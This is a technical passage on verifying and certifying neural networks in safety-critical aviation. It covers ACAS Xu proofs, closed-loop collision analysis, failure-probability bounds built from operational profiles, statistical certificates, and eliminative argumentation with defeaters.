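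*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a verifier of the same name. Not every property applied to every network, so there were 171 property-network pairs to check. The verifier proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. Of the refuted pairs, 35 concerned one property that the researchers had expected to hold, but they later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable.

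Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. The formal version covers this set of inputs:

| Input | Property 3 | Full operating range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −π to π |
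| Relative heading of the intruder | 3.10 to π | −π to π |
| Drone's speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

The five shares multiply to about one part in 40 million of the full range. The set leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters. It includes a relative heading of 3.12 but not −3.12, which is just as close to head-on.

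Property 4 also rules out "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is directly ahead and flying away. Since the two properties require the same thing of the output, they combine into one valid claim about both sets of inputs. An intruder crossing from the side is in neither set, so the combined claim does not cover it.

Property 8 failed on one network, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix this by retraining it. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 for the original network would not apply to the retrained one.

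Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five arbitrary points in one network. At three of them, the advisory was stable for changes of up to 0.1, but at another, Reluplex found a counterexample within 0.05. The size of the stable region at one point therefore does not reliably predict its size at another.

Later verifiers checked the same ten properties much faster, but the properties were no broader. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) used 186 property-network pairs with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas some of the original runs took days.

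### Covering the whole encounter

The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Such a guarantee needs closed-loop verification, which analyses the networks and the aircraft's movement together.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with bounds on how the aircraft can move. This gave guarantees for a simplified system, but looser bounds on the movement could lead to unsafe encounters. Even with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, the analysis needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided a circle of possible starting positions for the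 intruder into 629 arcs of 80 feet. Smaller cells give tighter bounds, and computers can check the cells in parallel.

Bak and Tran tried to cover the full range of speeds and positions. They worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these states into 1,267,200 cells and calculated, one second at a time, which earlier states could lead to them. If they could trace a cell back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found a route to a near-collision. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that a finite number of runs covered every case.

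The search found near-collisions within a minute, and they also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one encounter, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft when the system turned it back. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, so measurement errors and slow reactions cannot explain these failures.

Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system avoids near-collisions at the one-second intervals they checked. The proof went through 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original system without rounding, or speeds outside that range. At 964.1 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

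Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking. In the few that ended in a near-collision, the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second.

### Bounding the error between data points

Cells can also support a claim about accuracy. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method from Collins Aerospace for networks that approximate a function. The method divides the input space into cells and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each cell. Where the proof fails, it samples or generates more data and divides the cell further. If every cell passes, the error bound covers the whole input space, including the points between data points.

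A verifier can bound the network's output throughout a region, but data gives the correct output only at particular points. Bounding the error between them therefore requires an assumption about the correct function, such as a limit on its rate of change. Suppose the correct value at the centre of a cell is 10, the correct function changes at a rate of at most 3, and the cell extends 0.1 in each direction. The correct value then lies between 9.7 and 10.3 throughout the cell. If a verifier shows that the network's output lies between 9.8 and 10.5, the error is at most 0.8. This bound would fail a threshold of 0.5, although the true error might be smaller. In a cell half as wide, the correct value would differ from its value at the centre by at most 0.15, and the bounds on the network's output would usually tighten too.

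The guarantee for each cell depends on the assumption about the correct function, so the combined claim does too. If the correct function has a sudden jump that the data missed, the error bound can be wrong even if the verifier made no mistake.

### The number of cells

Clavière limits the method to low-dimensional inputs with known bounds. The reason is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 cells per dimension:

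| Dimensions | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 62,500 |
| 5 | about 10¹² |
| 10 | about 10²⁴ |

A computer checking a billion cells per second would take about 30 million years to cover ten dimensions. The runway classifier has 1,024 dimensions, so even two cells per dimension would produce about 10³⁰⁸ cells.

Cells can differ in size. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses an adaptive method that aims to cover as much of the input space as possible with cells in which only one advisory can occur, so it needs small cells mainly near the boundaries between advisories. But Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) note in *Out of the Shadows* that splitting can still produce exponentially many subproblems in the worst case, and the verifier has to prove them all. Their tool reduces the number by discarding parts of the input set that it has already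 proved safe.

Sometimes engineers can divide the situations that produce the inputs instead of the inputs. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does this for a camera that views a road. The image has many pixels, but only two variables describe the scene, so a two-dimensional grid can cover the possible scenes. The claim applies only to images that the model of the camera and road can produce. A wet road or a dirty lens would need more variables.

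Engineers often describe the input domain by giving each input a separate range, based on the training data. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this treats the inputs as independent, although sensor readings are often strongly correlated. The resulting box may, for example, combine the air pressure at sea level with the temperature at 10,000 metres. A proof over the whole box is still valid for the real inputs inside it, but a verifier may report counterexamples that could never occur. Liu proposes using a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a given set of points, which excludes many impossible combinations. But a hull built from recorded data may also exclude real combinations that nobody has recorded, and the proof would not cover those.

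Sampling avoids checking every cell but supports a weaker claim. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) criticises one sampling method because it covers the domain only "in expectation", while EASA's wording implies exhaustive coverage. It also criticises a method based on clusters of scenarios for ignoring interactions between parameters, the same gap as in one-at-a-time proofs.

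### Staying inside the verified region

Engineers can also restrict the network to the region they have verified. A monitor checks each input before the network uses it. If the input lies inside the verified region, the system uses the network's output. Otherwise, a slower program, a human operator or another fallback takes over. The safety case then doesn't have to assume that every input will lie in the region, because the monitor keeps the network from handling inputs outside it.

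The fallback has to be safe in any state from which it might take over, including the last seconds before a collision. The monitor becomes part of the trusted base, and a faulty sensor could make it accept an input it should reject. The restriction can also make the system useless. For example, the runway classifier would send almost every new photograph to the fallback. To rely on Bak and Tran's proof, a drone would need the rounding built in and would have to fly at 1,000 feet per second or more (about 1,100 kilometres per hour).

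For collision avoidance, the lookup table that the networks replaced can serve as the fallback. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared networks with the original table at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever they disagreed. The system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none. They built this "safety net" for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

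| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A full table would need at least 4,096 MiB, so both versions save a lot of memory. But in the system for climbs and descents, the 2% of points that the network gets wrong take up more than 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total from about 223 to 20 MiB.

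The combined system matches the table at 100% of the grid points. Between grid points, it rounds the input to the nearest one, whereas the original table interpolates. An earlier safety net was proved to agree with the table throughout 304,000 continuous boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation. Both versions guarantee only agreement with the table, so a claim that the system prevents collisions also needs evidence that the table prevents them. Size also remains a problem, because each network in the simplified system for turns has 53,792 grid points, while Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion for the corresponding part of the full ACAS Xu.

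### The aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983

The aviation industry does not yet have a finished standard for certifying machine learning. A joint committee formed in 2019 by two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing one under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role in assuring the safety of machine learning on aircraft.

As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft, with a committee meeting on 7 December and publication planned for 31 December 2026. Earlier planned dates were the end of 2025, which EUROCAE listed in mid-2025, and June 2026, which SAE International and EUROCAE gave that August in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator. The public could comment on a draft until mid-September 2025. Companion reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.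 Until the standard is published, a developer can claim in a safety case to follow a particular draft, but not to comply with the published standard.

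## From verified regions to a probability of failure

A proof covers a set of inputs, but a safety case often has to state how frequently the system will fail. To connect the two, we need to know how often the system meets the inputs that the proof covers. We can't infer this from the size of the verified region. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which concerns head-on traffic, covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' operating range, but a drone on a busy route might meet such traffic far more often than that.

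The operational profile supplies the missing information. It gives every set of inputs a share of use, which is the probability that the next input belongs to that set.

### The sum over cells

Suppose engineers divide all possible inputs into cells that leave no gaps and do not overlap. Every failure then happens in exactly one cell. The probability that the next input lies in cell i and causes a failure is the cell's share of use, wᵢ, times its failure rate, λᵢ (lambda), which is the probability of failure for an input in that cell. Adding up all m cells gives the probability of failure in use:

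*P(failure) = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ*

The evidence about a cell determines which failure rate a safety case can use:

| Evidence about the cell | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Proof that every answer in the cell is correct | 0 |
| Proof of correctness for 70% of the cell | At most 0.3, if inputs are spread evenly over the cell |
| Random tests without a failure | An upper bound that depends on the number of tests |
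| Proof that the answer is stable, but no evidence that it is correct | 1 |
| None | 1 |

A stable answer can be wrong, so a stability proof justifies a failure probability of zero for a cell only with further evidence that one correct answer applies to the whole cell and that the classifier gives that answer.

Assigning a failure probability of 1 to every cell without evidence gives an upper bound on the overall probability of failure. Counting only proven failures gives a lower bound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate both in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Their program divides the inputs into boxes, and a verifier sorts the boxes into safe, unsafe and undecided. It then splits the undecided box with the largest probability and repeats the process. For one ACAS Xu network and one property, the program showed in 47 seconds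 that the output is safe with probability between 0.985 and 1. For another network the range was 0.923 to 0.972, so that network violates the property with probability at least 2.8%.

Li and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) because it is the most popular model of noise. They do not use records of real encounters, so these ranges are not failure rates in flight. The ranges also widen as the number of inputs grows. For networks that land a rocket using nine inputs, the undecided share was between 8% and 65%.

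### A worked example

Suppose proofs establish that a system answers correctly in cells that account for 90% of use, and there is no evidence about the other 10%. The upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is too high for almost any safety case.

Testers then draw 3,000 random inputs from the remaining 10%, in proportion to how often each occurs in use, and find no failures. If the failure rate there were p, the probability of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.001, this is about 5%, and for any higher rate it is lower still. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.001. Here, "95% confidence" means that the method produces a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Provided that the proofs themselves are right, the bound on the total is

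*0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001,*

or one failure in 10,000 uses. Without the proofs, it would take about 30,000 failure-free tests of the whole system to reach the same bound. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the bound on the total would have been about 0.00016. Fixing the fault would create a new version of the system, which would need new tests and new proofs.

The 90% share usually comes from a sample too. Suppose engineers record 160 random inputs from real use and find that 144 of them, or 90%, lie in verified cells. They can then state with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 85%. With that figure, at most 15% of inputs fall in the other cells, and the bound on the total rises to 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015.

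This bound depends on two statements, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. If the two errors are independent, it rises only to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. To claim the same bound with 95% confidence, engineers could establish each statement with 97.5% confidence. This would take about 3,700 failure-free tests and just over 200 recorded inputs, with 90% of those inputs again in verified cells.

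### A reliability model for classifiers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turned the sum over cells into a method for estimating how often a trained classifier will give a wrong label in use. Their first example comes from a challenge by the company Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1. The method has four steps:

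1. Divide the inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. From the distances between data points with different labels, they estimated that cells 0.004 wide would be small enough. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use. They replaced every recorded data point with a small bell curve, added up the curves, and multiplied the height at the centre of a cell by the cell's area.
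3. Estimate each cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random points in the cell. The recorded data points in the cell provide the correct label. If the cell has none, the label that the classifier itself gives most often counts as correct. If the data points in a cell have different labels, the failure rate is set to 1.
4. Multiply each share by its failure rate, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

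They also ran the method on two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense:

| | Main example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on test data | 1.80% | 8.00% | 0.79% |
| Average failure rate, all cells weighted equally | 0.30% | 0.80% | 0.47% |
| Estimated probability of failure in use | 0.49% | 0.83% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting the cells by the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because most wrong labels occur near the middle of the square, where most inputs also fall.

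The first row of the table gives reason to doubt the last. If the test data are a random sample of use, their error rate estimates the same quantity as the last row, but it is nearly four times as high in the main example and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low failure rates in the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. The rule for empty cells may also explain the gap, because it counts every answer in an empty cell as correct if the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the larger gap for those data.

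The upper bound is doubtful as well. For the main example, the paper lists an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. A variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.88%. The published bound is correct only if the figure listed as the variance is actually the standard deviation.

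The method makes several assumptions that a safety case would have to defend:

- **The data represent use.** Developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every category, including rare ones, so that the classifier learns them all. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting for this with expert knowledge or records from similar products.
- **Each cell has one correct label.** The safe cell size is an estimate from existing data, and a new data point may show that the cells are too large.
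- **The estimates are independent.** Independent errors largely cancel out across 62,500 cells. But an error in the estimated profile would affect many neighbouring cells in the same direction, so the real uncertainty could be much larger. Dong and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify.

The method can use proofs instead of random points. If a proof covers only part of a cell, the paper sets the failure rate to the share of the cell that the proof covers. This must be a slip, because a fully verified cell would then have a failure rate of 1. The failure rate should be the share that the proof does not cover.

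### From points to pictures

There are far too many possible pictures to cover with a complete grid, so Dong and colleagues trained a second network that compresses each picture into a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits, 16 for small colour photographs) and can turn those numbers back into a picture. They estimated the operational profile in this compressed form, turned the data points back into pictures, and treated the slight variations of each picture as one cell. They then tested a random sample of these cells and calculated a weighted average.

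Because the result is no longer a sum over all inputs, it relies on the cells around recorded pictures being typical of the rest and on sampling being the main source of error. The assumption that each cell has one correct label also becomes harder to defend. For digits, the cells allow each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues changed the correct label of digits with changes of up to 0.4.

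The case studies compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered pictures. For a simulated underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered average precision on test data, a standard measure of how well a network detects objects, from 0.92 to 0.85, but it also reduced the estimated probability of misclassification in use. For a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80. According to the estimates, such a large loss could outweigh the gain in robustness. Neither average precision nor robustness alone would have been enough to choose between the training methods.

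The probability of misclassification still has to be linked to the probability of harm. Dong and colleagues used a fault tree for this in their underwater vehicle case, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. In one path, a misclassified object leads to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from equipment. They suggest setting the acceptable risk by comparison with human divers and remote operators, but note that data on human performance may be lacking.

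### Statistical certificates

Random samples can also replace a proof within a single region. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a result from the statistician Wilks. Suppose someone draws n random points from the region, runs the network on each, and notes the lowest output. The claim is that at least a fraction R of the region gives an output no lower than this. It is false only if all n points missed the part of the region with the lowest outputs, whose share is 1 − R. The probability of missing it every time is Rⁿ, so the confidence ψ (psi) is 1 − Rⁿ. The required number of samples is therefore

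*n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R).*

For 99% confidence that 99.9% of the region conforms, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9, so 4,603 samples are enough. If the lowest output among them is above the safety threshold, at least 99.9% of the region is safe, with 99% confidence. The number of samples does not depend on the network's size or input dimension, so the method can give an answer where a verifier runs out of time. The 3,000 tests in the worked example come from the same formula at 95% confidence.

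Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to the lowest and highest outputs together. This overstates the confidence because the claim can fail at either end. With 4,603 samples, the confidence that the outputs for 99.9% of the region lie between these two values is only about 94%. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 6,600 samples.

The method replaces each neuron's proven range in a verifier with a tighter range estimated from samples. Since an error in any neuron's range can invalidate the result, each range has to meet a stricter standard than the network as a whole. By the method's formula, a network with 100 neurons would need about 920,000 samples per neuron to give 99% confidence that all the ranges hold with at least 99.9% probability. In experiments, the method certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by an earlier probabilistic method.

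The remaining 0.1% can matter a great deal. A camera system that classifies ten pictures a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 36 failures an hour. The rate in use could also be much higher, because the samples are spread evenly over the region and real inputs may not be. If half of all real inputs fell within the remaining 0.1% of the region, the system could fail half the time and the certificate would still be true. Testers would have to sample according to the operational profile to use the result in the sum over cells.

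The formula also puts no limit on how bad the exceptions are, because it counts an output just below the threshold the same as one far below it. Marzari and colleagues therefore use the gaps between the lowest few samples to estimate how far the true minimum may lie below the lowest sample. This extends the claim to the whole region but assumes that the extreme outputs follow a particular kind of distribution. They also cannot calculate in advance how many samples they will need for a given precision.

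### Proposals for certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems using statistical bounds. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the disturbances the system has to withstand. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays within the limit. RoMA takes a correctly classified picture, creates random variations of it, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each variation. If these values follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong label. gRoMA averages the results for many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

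Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a figure from aviation. They divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. They set out the procedure but give no measured failure rate.

This procedure cannot reach the limit in practice. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, so the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the margin, as *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes. With 99% confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Failure-free testing would need only about 4.6 billion pictures, but each would need a known correct label.

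The proposal has other gaps:

- Because the procedure starts from correctly classified pictures, it leaves out every picture that the network gets wrong without any disturbance.
- The limit applies to an hour of driving, while the tools measure a probability per picture.
- Glare can strike a scratched lens, and separate tests of glare and scratches do not cover the combination.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact values for small ACAS Xu networks, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy for probabilities near one in a billion. They also acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the formal guarantee fails if the values do not follow a bell curve. This often happens when the input is text with random typing errors.

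*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a bound for systems whose next state depends partly on chance. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The required number of samples is

*N ≥ 2 / (α₁α₂) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),*

where m is the number of adjustable values in the function that serves as the certificate. If that function passes on all the samples, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of states have a next step that is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α₂. With m = 10 and the other three values at 1%, N is about 312,000. The guarantee covers a single step. If every step had an independent 1% chance of failure, a run of 100 steps would fail 63% of the time.

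Christensen and colleagues take the opposite view from Levy and Perl. They argue that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's requirements, because no finite set of tests can establish correctness across a large input space. With their safety net, the failure rate at every grid point is zero if the original table is correct, so it doesn't matter how often each point occurs.

### Attackers, drift and rare disasters

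The sum over cells applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and submits it on purpose. In the worked example, if the true failure rate outside the verified cells were 0.001, a random search there would find a failure after about 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker could then reuse that input, and the system would fail every time.

A directed search can succeed where random tests find nothing, as Bak and Tran's search for near-collisions at high speed did. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate's coverage.

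If the proof covers correctness and not just stability, the failure rate in a verified cell is zero no matter who chooses the input. A security claim should therefore rely on the verified region and leave out the averages. It must also explain what happens when an attacker submits an input from outside that region.

Drift, a gradual or sudden change in the operational profile, can invalidate the estimate even without an attacker. Suppose the share of use in verified cells falls from 90% to 60%. If the inputs outside those cells still have the same distribution as those in the tests, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. New kinds of input are worse, because the tests provide no evidence about them and their failure rate has to count as 1. If just 1% of use consists of such inputs, the bound rises to about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times the original.

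Engineers can detect some of this drift without knowing the correct answers, by measuring the share of inputs that fall into verified cells. This would reveal the fall from 90% to 60%, but not a change in the mix of inputs outside those cells. Dong and colleagues propose estimating the profile continuously during operation, with software that detects sudden changes, and updating the safety case to match. Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range.

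A system with a low probability of failure can also fail every time in a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose the system in the worked example fails whenever a child runs into the road at night, which happens in one of every 10,000 uses, and never fails otherwise. Its probability of failure is 0.0001, which meets the bound. There is about a 74% chance that the 3,000 tests would include no such case.

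Engineers can take severity into account by multiplying each term of the sum by hᵢ, the harm that a failure in that cell would cause:

*Expected harm = w₁λ₁h₁ + w₂λ₂h₂ + … + wₘλₘhₘ*

This shows which cells deserve the most attention, but a terrible failure can still look acceptable if its cell makes up a very small share of use. The most dangerous situations therefore need a separate limit on their failure rate, whatever their share of use. To show that the system fails in at most one in 1,000 cases of a child running into the road at night, testers need about 3,000 failure-free tests of that situation alone.

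## How to list and eliminate the doubts that remain

Every proof and every bound on a failure rate depends on conditions that may be false. The network in the aircraft may not be the one that the verifier analysed, or daylight may change a picture in ways that the proof did not cover. To address these doubts through eliminative argumentation, engineers list the specific reasons why a claim might be false or poorly supported, look for evidence against each one, and record those they could not rule out.

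### From Bacon to safety cases

Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that a long list of favourable examples is weak support for a law of nature, because a single contrary example refutes it. He said scientists should instead vary the circumstances in which the law might fail. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this idea into a system for grading hypotheses. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, recounts one of Cohen's examples. The biologist Karl von Frisch tested whether bees can tell colours apart by watching whether they returned to sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. The bees might have been following a smell or a shape, which repeating the same experiment could not rule out, so he varied those too.

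Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought this approach to assurance cases. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. The table below uses an example from their later paper, *Eliminative Induction*, in which the argument is "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird."

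| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | Runway classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | A slight change in brightness alters the label |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The proofs are for an older network |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety is too young to fly | Real light does not change every pixel equally |

A rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false, while the other two only remove the support for it. Bats can fly, so if Tweety is a bat, the claim that Tweety can fly is true even though the argument for it fails.

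Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, where n is the number of doubts that engineers have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, read as "i out of n". It can't be simplified like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one. A score of 0|4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false.

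Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a log that shows no user errors. They list six doubts:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review process may have been poor.
- The log may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The people in the trials may have been unlike the real users.
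- The conditions may have been unlike real use.

In the example, the first four doubts are eliminated and the last two are not, so the score is 4|6. Goodenough and colleagues care less about this score than about the two doubts left over, because these show what work remains. Someone could always raise another doubt about the review or the log, so they advise stopping when a further doubt would no longer be credible.

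### A worked example: changes in lighting

The only evidence for the claim "The runway classifier tolerates changes in lighting" is the brightness and contrast proofs for the prototype N₁, which cover brightness shifts of up to 0.5 and contrast changes of up to 10%. Getting from the proofs to the claim requires an inference that usually goes unstated: if these two changes don't alter the label, changes in lighting won't either.

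The table lists ten doubts and their statuses in a hypothetical project whose engineers have inspected the image-resizing program and checked which network file Marabou analysed.

| Doubt | Attacks | What would eliminate it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some brightness or contrast changes alter the label | Claim | Retraining, then new proofs without counterexamples | Open: Marabou found counterexamples for 139 images (brightness) and 42 (contrast) |
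| 2. There are more counterexamples among the 48 images whose brightness analysis did not finish | Claim | A longer run or a second verifier | Open |
| 3. A shadow darkens only part of the picture | Inference | A proof in which one region can darken separately | Open |
| 4. Glare turns bright areas uniformly white | Inference | A proof whose formula has a maximum brightness, and tests on real glare | Open |
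| 5. Brightness and contrast change together | Inference | A proof that varies both at once | Open |
| 6. Images from new flights are unlike the test images | Inference | A random sample of images from the intended use | Open |
| 7. Poor light misleads the system that finds and centres the object | Inference | Evidence about that system in the same light | Open |
| 8. Resizing turns an equal change into an unequal one | Inference | Inspection of the resizing program | Eliminated |
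| 9. The proofs are for a different network file | Evidence | A comparison of the two files | Eliminated |
| 10. Marabou wrongly reported "unsat" | Evidence | Proofs that a separate program can check | Accepted as residual |

Doubt 8 arises because the camera system cuts out a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and shrinks it to 32 × 32 before N₁ receives it. The light changes the large picture, but the proofs cover changes to the small one. Suppose the engineers find that the program replaces each block of 7 × 7 pixels with its average. If every pixel in a block rises by b, so does the average. If every pixel's distance from the mean μ is multiplied by c, so is the average's. A uniform change to the large picture therefore produces the same change in the small one, and the proofs apply.

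Existing proofs remove a small part of doubt 3. The proofs for noise of up to 0.05 let each pixel change independently, so they cover a shadow of any shape that darkens no pixel by more than 0.05. But they exist for only 235 images, and shadows on a sunny day usually darken pixels by much more than that. For noise of up to 0.1, Elboher and colleagues have proofs for only 14 images.

Doubts 4 and 5 look easier to address, because the extra layer that Elboher and colleagues used to encode brightness could be extended. For a joint change, it would compute

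*x′ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ) + b.*

With the image fixed, this formula is linear in b and c, so a verifier such as Marabou could treat both as free inputs. Elboher and colleagues plan to study simultaneous changes of this kind. For an overexposed picture, the formula would be

*x′ᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + b),*

where 1 is pure white. This can be built from the ReLU units that Marabou already handles, since min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z). Such a proof would cover even overexposure, but not a reflection in the lens that hides a person.

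Doubt 6 is harder because it concerns the world rather than the network. Airbus collected its video on 400 flights over two years, which probably included many kinds of weather. But the paper gives no breakdown by weather or time of day, so a reader can't tell how many test images show a wet runway at dusk.

Accepting doubt 10 as residual requires a reason, which here is that N₁ is a prototype and no pilot relies on it, so a wrong proof would do little harm. That reason would not hold for a product, so the doubt would have to be reopened.

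### Narrowing the claim

Goodenough and colleagues say that engineers who cannot eliminate a doubt can either fix the system or change the claim. For example, if a system sometimes fails in the cold, they can repair it, or claim only that it works above freezing and tell users not to operate it below that temperature.

If shadows were the only open doubt about N₁, the claim could become "N₁ tolerates changes in lighting under an overcast sky." A pilot can check this condition by looking out of the window. The condition "when no shadow affects the label" would be useless, because nobody on the aircraft could tell whether it held.

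With seven doubts open, the claim has to shrink much further:

*For 958 of the 1,145 test images that N₁ classifies correctly, the label stays the same when every pixel shifts equally by up to 0.5. For 1,103 of them, it stays the same when contrast changes by up to 10%. This assumes that only one of the two changes at a time and that another system has found and centred the object.*

The counts deal with doubts 1 and 2, and the wording excludes the situations in doubts 3 to 7.

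Narrowing the claim leaves the doubts in place. A safety case for taxiing still needs to show that the aircraft is safe in ordinary daylight, and the doubt about shadows now applies to the step from the narrow claim to this broader one. Unless something else justifies that step, such as a pilot who watches the runway, the case is incomplete.

The score can also easily mislead when engineers narrow a claim. The original claim scored 2|10. The narrow claim scores 9|10 if the engineers keep the seven excluded doubts on the list as eliminated, or 2|3 if they delete them. Either way, the score changes even though nobody has learned anything new about N₁.

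### Defeaters within a positive argument

A purely eliminative argument starts from the negative claim "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, starts from the positive claim "the system is safe" and gives reasons for it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how defeaters fit into such an argument.

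A reviewer can attach a defeater to any claim, piece of evidence, reasoning step or other defeater in the case. The defeater can begin as a vague doubt, such as "I think something is missing here". Each claim is then true, false or unsupported. A doubt that nobody has investigated makes the claim it points to unsupported, along with the claims above it, up to the top claim.

If investigation confirms the defeater, the developers have to change the case, and perhaps the system, or justify accepting the problem as a residual risk. If investigation refutes it, the case stays unchanged, and the defeater remains in the file as a comment for the next person who has the same worry.

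Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed light. The electrician argues that it works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that they may be in order today but fail next month. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers only part of the objection, since the switch or wiring could still fail. The electrician therefore has to expand the case to cover future failures, and a better claim would state how long the light should last.

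Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. The resizing doubt about N₁ could appear in the case like this:

1. The main claim is that the brightness proofs apply to the camera's pictures.
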